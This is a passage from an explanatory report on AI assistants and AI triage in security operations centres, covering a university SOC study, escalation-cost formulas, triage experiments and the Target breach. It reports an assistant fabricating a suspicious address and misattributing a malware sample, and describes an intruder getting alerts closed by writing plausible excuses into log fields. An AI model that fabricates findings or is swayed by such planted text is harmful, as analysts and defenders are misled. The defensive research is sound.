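Most of these lookups depend on an earlier result, and an analyst doing them by hand spends much of the time copying values between browser tabs. The assistant's interface shows each reasoning step, query and raw result as it arrives and keeps them afterwards. An analyst who doubts a sentence in the report can find the query behind it, ask a follow-up question, supply missing information or start again.

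All of the assistant's tools are read-only, so it cannot isolate a device, disable an account or close a ticket. Banstola and colleagues therefore argue that a run that goes wrong results only in "a wasted investigation". That is true of the assistant's direct actions, but a wrong draft could still do a lot of harm if it persuaded an analyst to close the ticket on a real attack.

Analysts can also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, known as a system prompt, without help from the researchers, and can save several sets of them. The instructions that Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou published for the earlier version tell the assistant to decide whether the traffic is malicious, then identify the device and its user, and then write the report. They also tell it to inspect the traffic itself, avoid relying too heavily on VirusTotal and make no more than two recommendations. An analyst who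 prefers to identify the device first, or who wants less raw log data in the report, can change the text.

In one case from the earlier version, an analyst noticed that the assistant had missed a piece of evidence. An alert had warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The assistant relied on the signature and on VirusTotal, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. The analyst, who was one of the researchers, told it to check the actual traffic. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", which resembled a database command. The assistant changed its conclusion to a likely false positive, and the analyst did not have to redo the investigation.

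Exchanges like this were uncommon once other analysts had the assistant. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no message after the opening request. These analysts started the investigation, waited for the draft and decided whether to use it. On most tickets, the analysts seem to have worked more like validators than collaborators, although the design allows for collaboration.

### Why screenshots made claims cheaper to check

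At first the assistant reported its lookups only as text. Banstola and colleagues say the text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. This was reasonable, because a language model can write that 17 engines flagged a domain whether or not any tool returned that result, and the sentence looks the same either way. To check it, an analyst has to find the raw result or run the lookup again, which uses up the time the assistant was meant to save.

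The researchers therefore changed the tools so that each lookup also opened the relevant web page and saved a screenshot. The model could produce only text, so it could not have made up the image. Analysts could now check a claim at a glance and attach the image to the ticket, as they had always done with their own screenshots. Of the 105 tickets that followed, analysts kept all of the assistant's screenshots in 78 and some of them in another 17.

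Banstola and colleagues think this change increased adoption the most. The assistant handled almost none of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four weeks they measured. They also report that the typical share of a draft surviving into the final report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but this is very weak evidence because only three tickets predate the screenshots. Other things also changed over the same period, including the default instructions and the analysts' familiarity with the tool. Stronger evidence that the screenshots helped is that analysts objected to text-only results, explained why, and started using the assistant after the researchers addressed their objection.

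A screenshot shows that a source displayed something, but not that the assistant searched in the right place or that the result is relevant to the case. One analyst had to point out that a search had come back empty because it covered only one type of log. In the clearest error of the study, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that displays visitors' internet addresses. Some password-stealing malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to a known sample as background reading. The assistant looked up that sample on VirusTotal and reported it as though it were on the computer, even though it had noted in its draft that no matching activity had turned up there. A screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign, but had to follow the reasoning to see the problem because each individual fact was correct.

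### What analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts kept all or part of the assistant's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed a report that recommended none.

The first figure is a weak measure of agreement. Banstola and colleagues scored how similar each draft was to the report the analyst filed, on a scale where even a report written from scratch gets about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and devices. The median was 94.2% when analysts deleted the recommended action and 97.2% when they kept it. Analysts often filed the assistant's account of the evidence but rejected its recommended action.

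Similarity also depended heavily on presentation. Under the original default instructions, the median was 69.8%. Partway through, the researchers added a second default that changed only the layout of the report, and its median was 94.2%. The median was highest, at 98.2%, with instructions that analysts had written themselves. Different analysts used the three versions at different times, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But if a new layout can raise reuse by around 24 points without changing the investigation, high reuse is poor evidence that the investigation was sound. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts trust the assistant more when they can shape it. That may well be right, but the study cannot show that the assistant deserved the extra trust.

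Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, found a similar pattern at a multinational company, where two researchers spent six months with the security team. Analysts disliked an early tool for writing log searches because it could not read the alert they were working on and filled in generic or invented values. They used it more after the researchers added a box for pasting in logs and the analysts contributed examples from their own work. Two of the researchers worked on both projects, so the studies are not fully independent. This study, too, concerns use rather than accuracy.

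The assistant probably saves time. Its three main users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and each believed it made them faster, though their figures for manual work are estimates from memory. In a small test of the earlier version, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed themselves on eight tickets, each done with and without the assistant. What they learned on the first attempt helped them on the second, so the fairest comparison uses only first attempts. Those averaged about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, on four tickets each. The three main users' times include the wait for the draft, and nobody recorded how much of the rest they spent on the evidence.

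The assistant drafted 38 benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious verdicts, and the study gives enough counts to work out what happened to each group.

Analysts closed 26 of the uncertain drafts as benign and left 12 as uncertain, so they must have closed the other two as malicious. In 29 tickets, either the assistant or the analyst was uncertain, but not both. Analysts resolved an uncertain draft in 28 of these, so in the remaining one the analyst must have changed a firm verdict to uncertain. The assistant and the analyst directly contradicted each other in seven other tickets, and each time the assistant had drafted malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

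That ticket could in principle have started as benign or as malicious. But analysts lowered the verdict on eight of the malicious drafts whose recommended action they deleted, and at most seven of those eight can have ended as benign. At least one therefore ended as uncertain, and it must be the remaining ticket. So no benign draft changed at all:

| Assistant's draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
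|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

The matching verdicts add up to 38 + 12 + 22 = 72, which is the number the study reports.

### The Cloudflare tunnel alerts

Fifteen of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign came from one signature. It fires when a device contacts an address made of four ordinary words followed by trycloudflare.com. Cloudflare's *Quick Tunnels* explains that anyone can use such an address to make a program on their own computer temporarily reachable from the internet, without opening an account. A student might do this to show a friend a half-finished website.

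The assistant could not find evidence to settle these alerts, so it called them uncertain. The analysts knew that students on this network routinely set up tunnels. Banstola and colleagues describe the assistant's uncertainty as "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure", meaning that it did not know how common tunnels were on this network.

The base rate does not show whether an individual alert is a real attack, though. The sample alert in the study links to Recorded Future's *BlueAlpha Abuses Cloudflare Tunneling Service for GammaDrop Staging Infrastructure* (2024), which describes how a group working for Russia's security service hides malware behind these tunnels. The report advises organisations to flag requests to trycloudflare.com addresses. Trend Micro's *Analyzing a Multi-Stage AsyncRAT Campaign via Managed Detection and Response* describes attacks in which a fake invoice led victims'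 computers to download scripts from four-word tunnel addresses, giving the attacker remote control.

The port number also complicates the explanation about students. According to Cloudflare, the program that runs a tunnel connects out on port 7844. The device in the sample alert contacted a tunnel address on port 443, the usual port for secure websites, so it was probably visiting a tunnel rather than running one. A student who had just set up a tunnel might well visit it to test it, but a computer infected in the way Trend Micro describes would also contact such an address. Traffic on port 7844 from the same device at about the same time would support the innocent explanation, so an analyst could look for that.

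A long run of harmless cases is less reassuring than it feels. If one tunnel alert in 100 came from malware, 15 in a row would all be harmless about 86% of the time. If analysts close these alerts without checking further because most are harmless, they will never find out if the malware rate changes.

Adding the local knowledge to the assistant's instructions, so that it stops calling these alerts uncertain, would save time. But any mistake in the analysts' assumptions would then also appear in the draft, and the assistant's agreement would no longer be a separate check. One analyst told the assistant that everything under the university's own domain was "not malicious", which is usually true but would be false for any university server that an intruder had taken over.

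### Did analysts trust the assistant too much?

Banstola and colleagues write that their observations "seem to alleviate" the concern that analysts trust AI too much and fail to check its output. There is evidence for this, as the analysts clearly did not approve everything. They changed a third of the verdicts. On 51 tickets they added at least one image of their own, which suggests that they had opened some of the tools themselves, and on 12 they filled in details about the device, user or traffic that the assistant had failed to find.

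One analyst also caught a fabricated detail. On a ticket about a tunnel alert, the assistant named a specific trycloudflare.com address as suspicious. The address fitted the pattern in the alert but did not appear in the alert itself or in any tool result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only because they happened to ask where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. They checked all 108 tickets for fabrications and found only this one, so fabrications were probably rare, but a single case can't show how often analysts would catch them.

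The direction of the changes is a bigger problem for their view. Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to less serious ones, and did not change any of the assistant's benign drafts. They were willing to overrule the assistant when it raised an alarm, but as in Microsoft's trial, that is little evidence of whether they would notice an attack that the AI had labelled benign.

All 38 of those drafts may have been correct. Most alerts are harmless, and the assistant, which labeled 40 tickets uncertain, may have kept "benign" for the obvious cases. Analysts may also have barely read drafts with a benign verdict. The results would look the same either way, because nobody independently established which tickets were real attacks. Even if all 38 drafts were correct, the sample is so small that the assistant's true error rate on benign verdicts could plausibly be as high as 8 or 9%.

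The same gap affects the seven tickets that the assistant drafted as malicious and analysts closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one, the ticket with the irrelevant malware sample, a clear error by the assistant, and the other six matters of judgement. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The analysts seem to have used "benign" to mean that no action was needed, while the assistant used "malicious" to mean that someone had attempted an attack. Both could be right about the same ticket, so the 67% agreement on verdicts partly reflects different uses of the words.

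On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the uncertainty the assistant had expressed and closed the ticket as benign. They may have had good reasons, as with the tunnels, but the final report then gives a confident conclusion without mentioning the doubt. Managers at this university are the first to review incident reports, and a manager who reads only the report can't tell that these tickets are the most worth a second look. The SOC could fix this with little effort by keeping the original verdict in the ticket and asking for a one-line reason whenever an analyst overrides it.

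The conditions also favoured careful checking. The analysts were experienced, the SOC had not officially approved the assistant, and they used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust may change if management formally adopts it. By the final two weeks, one of the heaviest users was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". This also raises the question of how long analysts would keep the skill to work tickets without it.

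Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. The most useful tickets to redo would be the 71 that analysts closed as benign, and the new analysts should not see the assistant's draft or the original verdict. One user estimated that an ordinary ticket takes 15 minutes by hand, so redoing all 71 would take about 18 hours. Some of the logs may no longer exist, and a second opinion can also be wrong, but the results would be the first real evidence of whether this team's oversight catches missed attacks.

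## Which uncertain alerts should reach a person: experiments with AI triage

Analysts at the university read a draft for every ticket they gave the assistant. A SOC with thousands of alerts a day can't do that, so it has to decide which alerts the AI may close by itself and which it should escalate to a person. SOCs often escalate the alerts for which the AI's confidence is low. But a 1% chance of a serious attack can deserve an analyst's time more than a 50% chance of a nuisance, so the rule has to account for potential harm as well as uncertainty.

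### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack, L the loss if the SOC misses it, c the cost of a review, and h the share of attacks that the reviewer misses. Closing the alert without review costs pL on average. Reviewing it always costs c, and the SOC still suffers the loss if the alert is an attack and the reviewer misses it, which adds phL on average. Closing is cheaper when

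pL < c + phL

Subtracting phL from both sides and dividing by (1 − h)L gives the threshold:

p < c / ((1 − h) × L)

Suppose a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $100,000. In Microsoft's phishing trial, h, the chance that a reviewer misses an attack, was 0.17 for attacks with a false benign verdict when the verdict was hidden and 0.46 when it was shown. The threshold for review is then 20 / 83,000, or about 0.024% (one alert in 4,150), with the verdict hidden, and 20 / 54,000, or about 0.037% (one in 2,700), with it shown. The threshold rises with h because a review that is more likely to miss an attack is worth less. If reviewers always accepted the AI's verdict, h would be 1 for these attacks and reviewing the alerts would never be worth the cost.

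In the earlier invented example, two of the 9,882 benign verdicts (0.020%) were wrong. That is slightly below both thresholds, so the SOC should close those alerts without review. But if a missed attack cost $120,000, a review with the verdict hidden would just pay for itself. Few organisations know their losses that precisely, so the formula is more useful for showing the threshold's rough size, a few hundredths of a percent. An AI that escalates only the alerts it finds "uncertain" may be using a threshold closer to 50%. One in 37 of the phishing emails that the agent called benign was an attack, so a review with the verdict hidden pays once a missed attack costs more than about $880.

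The formula leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags a share f of harmless alerts, and each false alarm costs F, the threshold becomes (c + fF) / ((1 − h)L + fF). In Microsoft's trial, f was 35% when the verdict was hidden and 14% when it was shown. At $80 per false alarm, the threshold is about 0.058% in both cases, so hiding the verdict no longer makes it worthwhile to review less risky alerts.

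It also assumes that the SOC can always buy another review for $20. A team with time for only 50 reviews a shift should choose the alerts where each minute of review prevents the most loss. The last alert it has time to review sets the real threshold, which may be far above 0.024%.

### A language model that closed real attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a language model as the last filter before the analysts' queue. Canale simulated a company with 200 people, 343 devices and 35 log sources, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulation included 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them. Conventional detectors picked out suspicious events, and another program combined weak signals about the same person or device into alerts. The language model received each alert, up to 25 of the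 events behind it, and background on the people and devices involved. It returned a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

In a day and a half of simulated activity, the model received 49 false positives and 59 alerts in which it could see at least one event from a real attack. Canale tried two Google models and also tested the smaller one with a stricter rule, which let it close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the conventional detectors gave the alert a risk score below 0.9.

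| Model | False positives closed, of 49 | Attack alerts closed, of 59 | Detected attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 45 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, stricter rule | 38 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 44 | 21 | 12 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives under the basic rule, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. The figures in the last column are lower because one attack often raises several alerts, and Canale counted an attack as lost only if no alert about it remained open.

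Canale got much better results by limiting what the model could close. In the final design, any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to an analyst. The detectors had also improved and linked more of the evidence about each attack. Across three simulations they found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 a day to 5.8. It still closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new simulations, it lost four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

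The detectors missed 82 attacks in the first three simulations. No escalation rule could have helped with these, because they produced no alerts for an analyst to review. Most were of types that Canale had held back when tuning the detection rules. The system detected 88% of attacks of familiar types and 17% of the others.

### Requiring more evidence before closing an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested GPT-4.1 on alerts for which it had to find the evidence itself. Researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM, then gave the model a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, the model could search the records before dismissing or escalating it.

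The researchers first tried five common ways of organising this work, including a single pass with at most three searches, a majority vote over several investigations, and two kinds of self-review. The single pass did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst method dismissed 70.2%.

The transcripts suggest why. One method, which searched step by step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the search looked in the wrong place, as once happened at the university. Four of the five methods also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody checks dismissals.

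The researchers' own system, AIDA, divides the work between three instances of the model. The first plans the searches and gives a verdict, citing evidence. The second receives the evidence but not the reasoning behind the verdict, and checks for contradictions and gaps. The third makes the decision or requests more searches. Closing an alert requires positive evidence that the activity is harmless, or a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

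AIDA dismissed only seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, or 18.4% of the total, while the other methods sent between 8.5% and 14.0%, but only 12 of the 230 were false positives. It ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The separate review probably deserves little of the credit for the fall in missed attacks. The deciding instance overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly, but every one concerned a harmless alert that the first instance had wanted to escalate. It removed false alarms and rescued no missed attacks. The researchers also tested parts of the system on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks:

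| Version of AIDA | Attacks caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger, with the challenger deciding | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

(Tokens are the units of text a model processes, so they indicate cost.) The investigator alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The improvement therefore seems to come from how AIDA gathers evidence and what it requires before closing an alert, though the researchers did not test these separately.

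### Why the results differ

Canale's results were worse even though Gemini 4 is much newer than GPT-4.1, so a weaker model doesn't explain the gap. Access to searches explains only part of it. When Canale let Gemini 4 investigate with tools, the model missed nine attacks instead of 12, but false positives rose from 3.3 a day to 9.3. Canale did not test a stricter standard of evidence for closing alerts.

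The more important difference is probably the difficulty of the alerts. In the AIDA test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A simple filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both measures. Nobody would have known about this pattern in advance, and the five simpler methods didn't detect it. But the test barely measures how well AIDA can distinguish attacks from harmless activity that triggers the same rule, and failed requests on a live website often have innocent causes. Canale's simulation included such look-alikes by design.

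The researchers also calibrated AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. They then tested the unchanged system on a second recording with different attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. Both recordings also come from the same collection.

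Counting alerts can also misrepresent the harm. The single-pass method escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from one kind of web scan, surely enough for an analyst to notice the scan. But AIDA missed four of the five alerts from the two rarest stages of the attack, including one in which the intruder gained extra privileges on a machine. That alert could easily matter more than a hundred scan alerts. In the formula, its L is much larger, so it should reach a person at a much lower p.

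Both tests contained far more attacks than live work does. They made up more than half of the alerts in Canale's run and 18% in the AIDA test. The table below estimates what would happen at a base rate of 0.2%, if the error rates stayed the same:

| | Canale's filter with Gemini 4 | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed | 90% | 99% |
| Attack alerts closed | 36% | 3% |
| Attack alerts among those closed, in the test | About a third | 0.7% |
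| Attack alerts among those closed, at a base rate of 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.006% |

If a review costs $20 and the loss is $100,000, people should review the alerts that Canale's filter closes, since 0.08% is above both thresholds. AIDA could close alerts without human review if its error rates held in a real SOC, but they may well not, because the test alerts were so easy to separate.

Canale acknowledges that the simulation uses ideal logs, which makes its positive results best cases. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found staged intrusions only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day. The AIDA system had no access to information such as approved maintenance or a machine's purpose. No analysts took part in either experiment, so the results count every attack that reaches a person as caught, as if h were zero.

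### Stated confidence as a guide to errors

The formula needs an estimate of p. The model's own confidence, the most obvious source, was a poor guide in Canale's experiment. Under the stricter rule, the smaller model missed 11 attacks even though its stated confidence was at least 0.9 each time it closed an alert.

Canale also calculated Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Smaller models that Canale trained for the task gave every alert a confidence of 0.9, because every answer in their training data had that value.

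AI models are also overconfident outside security. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to estimate the probability that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 percentage points for Claude and 21 for GPT-5.5. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also built a system that corrects its confidence using known outcomes and decides only the clearest cases. It was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided, and it sent a person 96.3% of the cases it would have gotten wrong. But the reported rates imply that it decided only about one case in six, so people would still have to review most cases. Saka also counts an error as caught when it reaches a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer would notice it.

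A SOC would find this kind of correction much harder because random sampling reveals little about missed attacks. To show with 95% confidence that attacks make up less than 0.024% of closed alerts, analysts would have to re-examine roughly 12,500 of them and find no attacks. Ranking alerts is easier, because a SOC with time for 50 reviews only needs to know which 50 alerts are the riskiest, and an overconfident model can still rank them well.

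Attackers can influence the ranking too. Canale had another model play an intruder who could write text in fields such as a command line, see the verdict and try again. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed, the intruder got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and that share did not rise within four. Direct orders to the model rarely worked, but plausible excuses, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix, often did. An escalation rule should therefore give weight to facts that an intruder can't write, such as whether the login came from a known device.

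Models can also be uncertain about easy cases. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) gave small open models the outputs of four detectors that had examined the same network traffic. On 300 records where the detectors disagreed, one model declined to decide 63% of the time, although a simple weighted vote was at least 99% accurate. Escalating the undecided records would have spent analysts' time on cases that the vote could almost always decide correctly.

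Training can also teach a model a bad threshold. Canale trained a small model with rewards of +1 for closing a false positive, 0 for sending one to review, −1 for closing an attack, and +0.5 for sending an attack to review. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to review, so closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4. That is more than a thousand times the threshold in the dollar example. In all six training runs, the model closed more attack alerts of unfamiliar types after training, between 43% and 86% compared with 36% before. Canale thinks the rewards may explain this but could not test it directly, and making the penalty for closing attacks five times as large gave mixed results.

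It's also unclear how a confidence score affects the analyst who sees it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested this, particularly for cases where one kind of error is worse than the other.

### A second AI as the reviewer

In the AIDA study, asking a model to check its own work made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 correct ones. Another, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 but overturned 132 correct ones. AIDA's separate judge overturned no correct decisions, but that depended on the model. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, extra rounds of investigation corrected 18 decisions but overturned 33 correct ones, and the system caught only five of 54 attacks.

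A separate AI reviewer can still miss the same attacks as the first AI. All five simpler methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, they would have had fewer than 20 misses in common. In the second recording, AIDA missed one attack because a search returned only the original alert, and all three instances reached the same conclusion from that incomplete evidence.

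A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence. Zhang tested this by corrupting three of the four detectors, which cut the models' accuracy to 8% or less. Adding a check based on the raw traffic data, which the corrupted detectors could not influence, raised accuracy to 84–88%. But when Zhang made the check unreliable, its errors carried over into the verdicts. Human analysts can also bring different evidence. For example, they may know about a supplier's month-end script that isn't explained in any log.

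Still, AI review is much cheaper. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, so under the formula, something like it is worth using on alerts that are far too safe for a $20 human review. Suppose a second AI flags only one in ten of the attacks the first one missed and, like AIDA, flags 1.2% of harmless alerts. A person then reviews everything it flags and misses 17% of the attacks among them. With a loss of $100,000 per missed attack, this arrangement pays for itself once p exceeds about 0.004%. The 9,882 benign verdicts in the invented example, at 0.020%, would qualify for it even though they don't qualify for direct human review.

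A second AI is therefore probably most useful for alerts that nobody would otherwise look at. The AIDA paper itself recommends human review for high-impact decisions.

### When escalating more catches less

Research on "learning to defer" studies how to divide cases between an AI and people. The simplest approach is to defer to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow. Learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right. If an AI is right 60% of the time on some type of alert and analysts are right only 55% of the time, deferring those alerts leads to more mistakes, even though the AI is uncertain.

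*A2C* (2024), an early framework for handling security incidents, lets the AI decline to decide, and an analyst who is also unsure can explore the case with it. It was tested in simulation. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) added feedback from analysts. One model assigns each alert a priority, and another decides whether to accept that priority or ask an analyst, then learns from the analyst's answer. On one of two public datasets, the system deferred 37% fewer alerts than the alternatives and was 13–16% more accurate on critical alerts. It also stores analysts' answers and applies them to matching alerts. This saves time, but if an analyst wrongly marks an attack as low priority, the system will repeat the mistake on every matching alert until someone corrects the record.

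Unlike these systems, Alves and colleagues' method, DeCCaF, limits how much work it sends to each person. It learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right on each kind of case, and gives more weight to more serious errors. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. An analyst may therefore get a case that a colleague would handle slightly better, because the colleague is more useful on other cases.

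Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications, which nine simulated fraud analysts and a model shared. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat an existing learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than random assignment. The researchers warn that a system like this could send the hardest cases to the best analysts and make them look worse than their colleagues. They suggest also assigning every analyst some cases at random, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data.

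DeCCaF treats an analyst as equally accurate on the first case of the day and the last. FALCON, the system presented in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), instead assumes that a person's accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls with each case. It learns to reserve people for the cases where they help most and to rely more on the AI as they tire.

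Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on image classification with simulated people. When these people's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, FALCON scored 72.4 on a measure that averages accuracy over different divisions of the work, and the best alternative scored 67.4. When they stayed accurate throughout, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8. The benefit depends heavily on how fast people tire. FALCON also did best when the simulated people followed a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

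An invented example shows why this matters for escalation. An AI ranks a day's alerts by risk, and one analyst has an eight-hour shift to review however many the SOC escalates. A longer queue includes more attacks but leaves less time for each alert:

| Alerts escalated | Minutes per alert | Attacks in the queue | Share the analyst catches | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |
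| 100 | 4.8 | 9 | 70% | 6.3 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

Going from 100 alerts to 200 adds one attack, which the analyst has a 50% chance of catching, so the analyst catches 0.5 more attacks on average. But the analyst's catch rate drops by 20 percentage points on the nine attacks already in the queue, so 1.8 more of those are missed on average. The earlier formula leaves this out because it treats h as fixed. Each extra alert makes every other review a little worse, and the SOC should add that loss to the $20.

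The order of the queue also matters. If the analyst spends a fixed ten minutes on each alert and takes the riskiest first, adding alerts at the end doesn't harm the earlier reviews. In practice, alerts arrive all day, so reviewing a trivial one at nine can leave the analyst more tired when a serious one arrives at noon.

The catch rates in this example are assumptions. Microsoft's trial measured real analysts' miss rates but did not vary queue length, and DeCCaF and FALCON used simulated people. A SOC could measure its own catch rates by planting the same kinds of simulated attacks on quiet and busy days. If analysts catch clearly fewer on busy days, the SOC may do better to escalate fewer alerts or hire another analyst.

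## Automatic containment: when a supervisor can still intervene

Escalating an alert does not stop an attack until somebody acts on it. In 2013 the American retailer Target had software that could delete malware automatically, but its security team had reportedly turned that function off. Thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers. The software was far simpler than today's AI agents, but organisations that deploy those agents face much the same choice about whether a person must approve an action first.

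### The Target breach

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside analyses, because Target had not yet finished its own investigation. The intruders got in on 12 November 2013, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of Target's cash registers with a program that copied card details during payment. They also began installing a second program on one of Target's servers to send the stolen data out.

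Target's security software detected this repeatedly. Symantec's antivirus flagged the server around 28 November. A FireEye detection system raised an urgent alert each time the intruders installed or updated the second program, first on 30 November and again around midnight on 2 December. It also identified the outside servers that would receive the data.

Security staff in Bangalore saw the FireEye alerts on 30 November and passed them to Target's headquarters in Minneapolis, according to *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. A Target spokeswoman said the team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Data started leaving the network on 2 December. Target began investigating only on 12 December, after the Justice Department warned it about suspicious card activity. It then removed nearly all the malware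 from its registers within three days.

Two security consultants were sympathetic, telling Reuters that FireEye had given the threat the generic label "malware.binary", which gave staff very little information, and that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. They also said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned automatic deletion off because the system sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and halted email and web traffic. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes a security chief at another FireEye customer who called the decision to turn it off "not unusual".

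Automatically deleting the second program would have bought Target some time by blocking one way out. But the registers were already infected and the intruders still had access to the network, so they might well have tried another route. Businessweek, which broke the story of the missed alerts, probably overstated the case when it argued that the software could have stopped the breach "without any humans doing anything".

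Target, though, had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the first theft of data. That is ample time for a person to approve a deletion, so the breach is poor evidence that human approval is too slow. It shows that approval can fail even when there is plenty of time, because the attack continues if staff misjudge an alert or never get round to it.

### What the two kinds of mistake cost

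By early 2017, Target (2017) had recorded $292 million in expenses from the breach. Insurance covered $90 million, leaving Target to pay $202 million. These figures include legal fees and provisions for claims, but not sales that Target lost because customers stayed away.

The opposite mistake occurred on a large scale in April 2010, when a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to treat a core Windows XP file as a virus and quarantine it. Press reports at the time described computers at companies, universities and hospitals that restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection, and some hospitals postponed operations. Technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time because computers without a network connection couldn't receive a fix remotely.

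The losses were spread across so many organisations that no single set of accounts shows them, as Target's accounts show its losses. As a rough comparison, if one organisation lost the use of 10,000 computers for a day, at $300 each, the cost would be $3 million, about 1% of Target's. But money is a poor measure of what happens in a hospital without computers, and a bad update can hit thousands of organisations on the same morning.

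Target's decision to switch off automatic deletion may have been reasonable. If the function had made one mistake a day, at $10,000 each, the mistakes would have cost $3.65 million a year. Assuming it would also have prevented the whole $292 million loss, leaving it on would have saved money only if the chance of such a breach was above about one in 80 each year. If deletion had only an even chance of stopping the intruders, the threshold would have been about one in 40. The cost and frequency of mistakes are invented, but they show how a sensible security team could have made the same decision. Most of the other customers who switched the function off presumably never had a comparable breach.

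### Automation levels in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, has two systems that act on their own. The first, automated investigation and remediation, examines a computer after an alert and removes malicious files. The second, automatic attack disruption, cuts off computers and accounts during an attack.

Administrators sort computers into groups and choose one of five automation levels for each group. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists the levels, and Microsoft explains elsewhere how they affect attack disruption:

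| Automation level | Malicious files | Containment by attack disruption |
|---|---|---|
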